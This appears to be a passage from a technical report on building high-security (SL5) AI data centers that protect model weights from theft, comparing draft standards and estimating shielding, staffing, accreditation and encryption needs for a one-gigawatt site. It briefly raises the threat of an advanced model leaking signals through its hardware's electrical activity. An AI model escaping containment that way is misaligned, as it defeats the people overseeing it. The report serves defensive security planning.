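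SenL-5 staff must escort everyone else who enters a protected area, including SenL-4 staff and vendors' technicians, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Every terminal on the SL5 Network has to be inside a protected area, even in a remote office. Taken literally, these rules require each researcher who uses the network either to belong to SenL-5, the top tier, or to work under constant escort. A later version will presumably have to relax the rule for offices or put far more people in the top tier than the draft seems designed for.

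### What comes from government rules

Thiergart and colleagues take most of their building rules from ICD 705, the directive on SCIFs, and write their other requirements as additions to the federal catalog of security controls. They plan to base the complete standard on IL6 but haven't yet mapped the standard to it. A laboratory that followed only the current draft would therefore miss many ordinary controls.

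| Subject | Usual government practice | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the site's risk | A government official | The company's chief security officer or site security manager |
| Vetting for unescorted access | A government clearance | The company's own SenL-5 vetting |
| Guards' response with open storage | 5 minutes, or 15 with an outer layer of protection | 5 minutes |
| Radio shielding | Where a specialist decides the site needs it | Around all protected areas, and again around racks that process weights |
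| Hardened conduit for cables | Unencrypted traffic | All enclave traffic that leaves the protected area |
| Outgoing data | Review by people or filters | A physical limit on speed from enclaves, plus monitoring |
| Code on accelerators | The system's general software controls | Only code with an approved signature |

The change in who accepts the risk is probably the weakest part, because the site security manager could both inspect the construction and accredit the result. The authors say it is an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

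Most of the additions deal with machines. SCIF rules cover who may enter a room in much more detail than what a processor in the room may run. The second layer of shielding is partly a precaution against the models, since an advanced model might be able to send signals by varying the electrical activity of its hardware. The draft otherwise leaves defenses against misbehaving models to later versions.

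### How much can leave an enclave

The limit on outgoing data is supposed to work even if every other defense fails, because an attacker who controls the enclave's software still can't send data faster than the hardware allows. The draft doesn't specify a rate, so the figures here assume a link that carries one megabit per second and a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, or two terabytes in all.

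Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, which would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days, to pass through that link. The thief would have to fill the link the whole time, leaving no room for legitimate work, so someone should notice. To avoid attention, the thief could use only a tenth of the capacity, but the transfer would then take about five years.

At one megabit per second, the same link can carry far more text than 2,000 researchers could read. A token, the unit of text that language models process, is about three quarters of an English word and takes roughly four bytes. The link can therefore carry about 31,000 tokens per second, or 2.7 billion a day, which is about a million words per researcher per day.

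The link is much more restrictive for AI agents. If each agent produced 50 tokens per second, the link could carry the output of about 625 at once, but a laboratory that had automated its research might want many thousands. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's private reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave. They also suggest sending out only a general plan for each experiment and letting weaker models on the outer network write the code. The link is far too slow for a public service. Sending 100 million users 1,000 tokens a day each would require about 37 times its capacity.

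The theft could take less than 185 days, because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. RAND advises designers to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, since a thief could compress them or take only the most useful parts. At a tenth of the size, the theft would take about 19 days. To get back to 185 days, the laboratory would have to slow the link to 0.1 megabits per second, enough for only about 60 agents.

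RAND's limits are stricter than one megabit per second. Its level 5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month averages about 0.15 megabits per second, and copying out a two-terabyte model at that rate would take 40 months. At level 4, RAND suggests a limit of perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year, or about 0.025 megabits per second for this model. The level 5 limit is looser for a model of this size, because 600 gigabytes a year is 30% of the weights. The level 4 limit would presumably still apply to network links, since each level includes the controls below it.

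The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, with little lost work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. Based on the arithmetic, both could be right about different laboratories. A limit suits a laboratory whose researchers mostly read answers and charts, but obstructs one that needs to move large results out of the enclave. It also does little to stop someone from collecting the model's answers to train an imitation, because the link is meant to carry those answers.

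### Training across several sites

When a developer trains one model at two sites, each site usually has a full copy of the weights and trains on different data. After each step, the sites exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight. For the model above, one uncompressed exchange is again about two terabytes, so a single step would take 185 days through the enclave's link. A large training run takes many thousands of steps. Even one exchange per day would need about 185 megabits per second in each direction.

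The draft requires larger transfers to travel on encrypted drives. It gives one speculative example, a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which couriers carry gradients between sites once a day. Two terabytes fit easily on one drive, and some training methods let sites work separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges, though this usually makes training less efficient. But the accelerators would have to wait for the courier or keep working from out-of-date weights. A cluster like Amazon's Project Rainier, which extends over three states, would have to be split into at least three enclaves.

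The drives are also a security problem, as removable media were in the Schulte, Snowden and Manning cases. If drives holding gradients or whole models leave the building every day, an insider has a plausible reason to be carrying one. Encryption and two-person approval reduce the risk, but the speed limit on outgoing data no longer does, because the drives bypass it.

Thiergart and colleagues might relax the rule if someone could settle their open question about whether long-distance links can be made safe.

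### Would it stop a state?

The draft also leaves questions about vetting open. It suggests that laboratories may need government help to check their staff well enough against this attacker. State privacy laws in California and Illinois may make it hard to monitor employees closely, and the draft has no settled standard for screening foreign staff. The team that defined the five levels has since proposed a national program to reach SL5. The plan, published by the think tank IFP, covers hardware, software, personnel and facilities.

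Specialists interviewed by RAND disagreed about how much protection is possible, with opinions ranging from level 3 being enough against anyone to no system ever being able to seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The pessimists can point to severe breaches at US intelligence agencies, which happened despite Secret and Top Secret controls. A company that copies the controls these agencies wrote might do no better, especially if it also certifies its own work.

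The leak cases support part of this argument, but the insiders in those cases copied large amounts of data with no hardware limit to stop them. A weight enclave addresses that failure, as long as the laboratory controls drives as strictly as cables. The design is less convincing against an attacker who alters the accelerators during manufacturing or recruits two custodians. It should make theft slower and easier to notice, but the published designs do not show how often it would prevent theft altogether.

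### Designs for running models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility that only runs finished models, which is an easier problem than isolating training. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with one-way data diodes. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the designs of the most important components meet their specifications.

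RAND says operators could build such a facility today with proven technology, a large change from its view of level 5 two years earlier. The facility would need fixed software, limited connections and very little physical access. Those limits are tolerable for a model that answers questions for an emergency service or a military headquarters, but they would make frontier training close to impossible, because researchers change the training software every day.

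### NIST's draft

NIST, the government's civilian standards agency, published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239) on July 27, 2026, and took comments until September 25. The draft, by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers such as those at the national laboratories. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) connects the draft to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers.

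Guo and Tomlinson divide a data center into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management. They find that the access zone differs most from a supercomputer's, because an AI data center may have to handle questions from the public, fetch outside data and share models with other organizations. More users and more outside data also require more logging and monitoring. In a very large cluster, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, which makes it harder to tell an attack from an ordinary fault.

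The draft is much less demanding than the SL5 one. It mentions speed limits on incoming and outgoing data as an option for some high-security sites, and notes that operators sometimes need physical air gaps. It covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power and cooling controls, suppliers and staff to other work. Private companies don't have to follow it, and it doesn't apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for them agree.

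NIST may still settle on a stricter standard. NIST (2026) scheduled talks on both the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for level 3 for a workshop in July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that frontier training sites are a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value, and that the threat to them grows as models become more capable. On that view, a single standard for all AI data centers would be too weak for the leading laboratories or too expensive for everyone else.

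### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to train AI companies' models on classified data in accredited data centers. This is also isolated training, but mainly to protect the government's data. A company would presumably bring in a model it had already trained on its ordinary cluster. If a spy had stolen the original weights from that cluster, the accredited center would protect only what the model learned afterwards.

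The plan can use existing rules much more directly than a private laboratory can. The data is already classified, so the government can accredit the building, clear the staff and prosecute anyone who leaks it. Further training an existing model also usually takes far less computing power than training a new one, so it might fit in the classified cloud regions vendors are now expanding.

The trained model is the difficult part because, as Guo and Tomlinson note, it can be hard to prove that a model hasn't memorized sensitive data. Officials would therefore probably have to keep the new weights on a classified network and decide who may use the model. If it was trained on data from several compartments, an analyst approved for only one might be able to get secrets from the others by asking it. Training a separate model for each compartment would avoid this, but would cost more and lose some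 of the benefit of combining the data.

The Pentagon's May agreements with eight companies were to put commercial AI on classified networks, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced that training on classified data has begun. If such training begins, it could provide operating experience that the published designs all lack, including how long it takes to approve new training code and how often engineers need outside help.

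## Applying classified practice to a one-gigawatt training site

Nobody has built a frontier training site to classified standards, so any estimate of what it would take has to be calculated. The example used here is a hypothetical new one-gigawatt site in the United States, owned by a private laboratory that trains unclassified models there and serves its customers from elsewhere. The laboratory wants to apply the government's practices to the whole site. Published data supply most of the inputs on power, floor area and construction time. Several inputs on staffing and engineering are only plausible guesses, so results that depend on them could easily be off by half.

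### Racks and accelerators

A one-gigawatt site could power about 5,100 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell racks, or 367,000 GPUs at 72 per rack. This assumes each rack needs 196 kilowatts, the figure in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which adds overheads for other computing equipment, cooling and electrical losses to HPE's rating of 132 kilowatts per rack.

Cooling is the main uncertainty in estimating how many GPUs a one-gigawatt site can run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that a site's peak power is 1.2 to 1.4 times what its computing hardware draws, which gives about 340,000 to 400,000 GPUs. If the computing hardware alone drew a gigawatt, the figure would be closer to 480,000.

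The site would have the computing power of about 930,000 H100s, between that of New Carlisle and Abilene. El Capitan has about an eighth as many accelerators and a twentieth of the computing power. The 100,000 GPUs that Amazon plans for classified work would fill a little over a quarter of the site. Under Epoch AI's cost model, a site like this would cost about $30 billion, including the chips.

### Floors, walls and pipes

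Each building at Abilene covers 484,960 square feet, according to a blueprint that Epoch AI cites, and uses about 147 megawatts. A one-gigawatt site would therefore need seven such buildings, with a total of 3.4 million square feet of floor space. Estimates of the power per building range from 139 to 190 megawatts, so the site might instead need six or eight. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* gives a similar ratio for New Carlisle, where the plan is 6.9 million square feet for 2.2 gigawatts, or about 3.1 million per gigawatt.

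At Area Development's prices of $350 to $1,000 per square foot, 3.4 million square feet of SCIF would cost $1.2 billion to $3.4 billion, or 4% to 11% of the cost of the site. The extra cost is probably lower, because those prices include ordinary construction that the laboratory would pay for anyway.

Radio shielding has to cover the roof and floor as well as the walls. If each of the seven buildings is one story, 30 feet high and twice as long as it is wide, together they have almost four miles of outside wall. The surface to shield totals 7.4 million square feet, more than 90% of it roof and floor.

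Liquid cooling makes a building easier to shield than air cooling would, because it needs much smaller openings in the walls. About 105 megawatts of heat has to leave each building. If the water warms by 10°C and flows at three meters per second, three 24-inch pipes can bring it in and three can take it out, or eight pipes in total with a spare in each direction. To remove the same heat by blowing air through the walls, the operator would have to move about 3,500 times the volume. Each pipe still needs an opening of about 450 square inches, nearly five times the size at which a vent in a SCIF generally needs bars. Each also needs a non-conducting section so that it doesn't carry signals outside.

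Power feeds add more openings. If each feed carries 20 megawatts, a building needs at least eight feeds, but SCIF rules call for a single entry point. The whole site would have more than 110 large openings for pipes and feeds. An accrediting officer could reasonably approve this many if the designers grouped them in one or two guarded utility rooms per building.

Filters on the power feeds can block faint signals but can't hide the site's total demand. Epoch AI notes that large GPU clusters can cause swings of hundreds of megawatts, which would let a utility see when a training run starts or fails. Malicious software could also leak an encryption key by varying the load. Batteries that smooth the load would help with both problems.

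### Shielding the hall or the racks

A laboratory could try to save money by shielding only the racks that hold weights. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts a rack's footprint at about half a square meter. A shielded cabinet around each rack would have roughly 100 square feet of surface, so 5,100 cabinets would need about 500,000 square feet of shielding, a fifteenth of what the halls would need.

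Shielding individual cabinets saves material but requires many more openings. Two coolant pipes per cabinet require 10,200 openings, before counting power and fiber. Technicians would also open the cabinets hundreds of times a week for repairs, and each door has to seal tightly again afterwards. The laboratory can't avoid this by shielding only a few racks, because nearly every accelerator in a large training run holds part of the weights.

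The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for both kinds of shielding, but its appendix, *Open Questions*, leaves undecided how much the racks must weaken signals and whether an enclave should be separated at the level of the rack, the room or the building. It also leaves open how to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several protected areas share.

Under ordinary government practice, the site might not need radio shielding. The Abilene site covers 875 acres, which leaves room to keep outsiders hundreds of meters from the halls. A radio signal spreading freely is 2,500 times weaker at 500 meters than at 10 meters. For a laboratory with that much land, shielding the halls is probably better than shielding thousands of cabinets. A specialist should measure the signals before the laboratory does either.

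### Technicians and pairs

There is little published data on how many people run these sites. Amazon promised at least 1,000 jobs when it announced the Indiana project in 2024, but that figure includes guards, managers and office staff, so repairs are a better starting point for an estimate.

If 2% of accelerators fail each year, the site will lose about 140 a week. The rate could be much higher. Meta reported 220 failures of GPUs or their memory in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, which is about 9% a year, or 640 a week at this site. If there are two other faults, such as a bad cable or power supply, for every failed accelerator, and each repair takes one technician three hours, then eight to 34 technicians would be busy at any given moment. The numbers for the other posts in the table are guesses, including three people per building for power and cooling.

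| Work | Posts on each shift | Extra posts for two-person integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware repair | 8 to 34 | 8 to 34 |
| Networks, storage and software | 10 | 10 |
| Power and cooling | 21 | 0 |
| Total | 39 to 65 | 18 to 44 |

At five people per round-the-clock post, the laboratory would need 195 to 325 people. Two-person integrity, which puts a second person on all work that touches the computers, would require another 90 to 220. If each of those extra people cost $200,000 a year, they would add at most $44 million a year. This practice is expensive for an office, but here it would cost less than 1% of the site's depreciation, which would be about $6 billion a year if the site lasted five years.

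Clearing these 285 to 545 people would add little to DCSA's backlog of 121,000 investigations. A Top Secret clearance takes about eight months on average, which is less than the fastest construction schedule, so the laboratory could apply when construction began and have most of its operators cleared in time. The obstacle is that a company with no classified work has no sponsor for the clearances.

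Researchers are harder to accommodate. If 2,000 researchers each submitted ten jobs a day and each review took ten minutes, the laboratory would need about 420 full-time reviewers. It could afford them, but they would be hard to find, and every experiment would have to wait for review.

### Builders

According to press reports in 2025, about 4,000 construction workers were on the New Carlisle project and more than 6,000 on the Abilene project. Clearing 6,000 builders to Top Secret would cost about $32 million at DCSA's 2023 price. Waiting eight months for their clearances makes no sense on a project that might take a year, especially since many of the trades are on site for only a few months.

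SCIF rules don't require the builders of domestic sites to hold clearances, so the laboratory could check everyone's identity and use a smaller, better-vetted crew to install the shielding, alarms and racks.

The site would also open in stages. When the first building holds valuable weights, thousands of people may still be working on the other six. Giving each finished building its own fence, gate and power supply would keep construction workers out of it without having to escort each of them.

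### Construction and approval times

The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's research page *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years across the sites that Epoch AI tracks. Colossus 2 was expected to be the fastest, with a target of 12 months to reach a gigawatt, according to Quartz (2026).

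Accrediting a facility takes 12 to 18 months, so it could take as long as building one. If the laboratory applied for approval only after finishing the whole site, the wait would cost $6 billion to $9 billion in lost value, at $500 million a month, which is several times the likely cost of SCIF construction. If accreditation began with the first drawings and the site took two years to build, there might be no wait.

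The laboratory could schedule perimeter inspections and attack tests for the period after a building gets its roof, while contractors install equipment and connect networks. Epoch AI assumes this period typically lasts 150 days before the building starts operating. The laboratory could also approve one building at a time. Delaying one building by a month costs about $70 million, and an inspector who has approved the first of seven identical buildings should be able to check the rest faster.

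Approval has to continue after the site opens, because a new generation of chips arrives about every year. If the laboratory replaced a fifth of its racks annually, about 20 new ones would cross the boundary each week. Each rack has 18 computing trays, so the original delivery would include about 92,000 trays. If two people spent half an hour checking each tray for tampering, the work would take about 50 person-years, or 100 inspectors for six months. Checking the annual replacements would then require about ten full-time inspectors.

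Newer racks may also need more power and cooling than the old ones. A sensible design would include spare openings for pipes and cables, sealed until needed, so that nobody has to cut through an approved wall every year.

### Training across two sites

Suppose the laboratory builds a second site and trains one model on both, with each site sending its gradients to the other after every step. For a model with two trillion parameters at 16 bits each, each site would send 32 terabits per step. Epoch AI's example of distributed training has a step about every five seconds and allows a quarter of a second for the exchange. To meet that limit, the link would need to carry 128 terabits per second each way.

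Companies already build links that can carry this much traffic. Lockwood quotes Scott Guthrie of Microsoft as saying that the company's network between AI data centers supports up to 400 terabits per second.

Viasat's *KG-142 Ethernet Data Encryptor (EDE-CIS)*, which NSA has certified, carries 100 gigabits per second each way, so one layer of encryption would take 1,280 devices at each end. A second layer from another supplier would double that to 2,560 if its devices were equally fast. The devices are thin enough for all 2,560 to fit in about 60 racks at each site. General Dynamics' *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions* advertises a unit eight times as fast, which would cut the number to 160 per layer at each end, but doesn't say that NSA has certified the modules that reach this speed.

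The number of encryptors depends much more on the training method than on the encryptor. If the exchange could overlap completely with computation, it could take the full five seconds, and 64 of Viasat's devices per layer would be enough at each end. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a method called Decoupled DiLoCo, in which separate "islands" of computing train with much less communication. NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training* reports that the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second across eight data centers, against 198 for the conventional method. The same reduction here would cut the number of encryptors from 1,280 to six, though it isn't clear that it would hold for a model this large.

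Even with only six encryptors, the link could carry a complete copy of the weights to a compromised second site in about a minute.

Traffic between the seven buildings is a harder problem for encryptors. Epoch AI puts each rack's external network capacity at 28.8 terabits per second. If a tenth of that crossed between buildings, each building would need about 21,000 of Viasat's devices. It is much more practical to use hardened conduit between the buildings and, once chips support it, encryption on the accelerators. Firewalling this traffic would also be difficult. The Foundation for American Innovation lists the lack of inspection and enforcement points in accelerator networks as one of the main gaps in current standards.

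### Isolating one building

The laboratory could instead make one of the seven buildings a weight enclave and run the other six as an ordinary, well-guarded data center. The enclave would hold about 730 racks and 52,500 GPUs, close to El Capitan's 44,544 accelerators, so the weapons laboratories' experience would apply much more directly. About 1.1 million square feet of surface would need shielding. With two people on each sensitive task, a staff of 65 to 95 could run the enclave around the clock.

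The drawback is that training would be slower. A training run that takes 100 days on the whole site would take about 700 in one building, and two new generations of chips would probably arrive before it finished. The laboratory could do most of the training in the other buildings and only the last stages in the enclave, but a thief could then steal a nearly finished model from those other buildings. An enclave of this size is better suited to running and studying the most valuable models than to training them from the beginning.

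In the table below, "now" means the laboratory could adopt the practice with existing products and legal powers. "With redesign" means it would have to change the practice or the site substantially. "Blocked" means a law, a missing sponsor or a technical limit prevents adoption. The last column shows what happens if the laboratory isolates only the one-building enclave, with an outgoing link of one megabit per second.

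| Practice | Whole site | What decides it | Enclave only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCIF-standard walls, alarms and guards | Now, in new buildings | At most 4% to 11% of the site's cost | Same |
| Radio shielding around halls | With redesign | 7.4 million square feet of surface and over 110 large openings | Same, with a seventh of the surface |
| Shielded racks | With redesign | 5,100 cabinets and 10,200 coolant openings | Same, with 730 cabinets |
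| Two-person integrity for hands-on work | Now | 90 to 220 extra people | Same |
| Need-to-know for weights | Now | Few jobs require a copy | Same |
| Government clearances | Blocked | No sponsor, and about 42% of researchers might be ineligible | Changes to "with redesign": a small classified contract might cover many of the 65 to 95 operators |
| Vetted builders | With redesign | 4,000 to 6,000 workers and an eight-month wait for clearances | Changes to "now": company checks on roughly 600 to 900 workers |
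| Accreditation before use | With redesign | $6 billion to $9 billion lost if it starts after construction | Same, with about a seventh of the loss |
| Testing on an open network, then isolating | With redesign | About 20 new racks a week | Changes to "now": one move, if all the racks are replaced together |
| Human review of every program | With redesign | About 420 reviewers for 2,000 researchers | Changes to "now": about 42 reviewers if 200 researchers use the enclave |
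| NSA's Type 1 encryptors | Blocked | Available only to the government and its contractors | Same |
| Two commercial encryptors in series for office links | Now | A 100-gigabit link gives 2,000 researchers 50 megabits per second each | Same, for the network outside the enclave |
| Encrypted links for training across two sites | With redesign | 1,280 encryptors per layer at each end, or about six with less communication | Changes to "blocked": even the reduced traffic is about 500,000 times too fast for the outgoing link |
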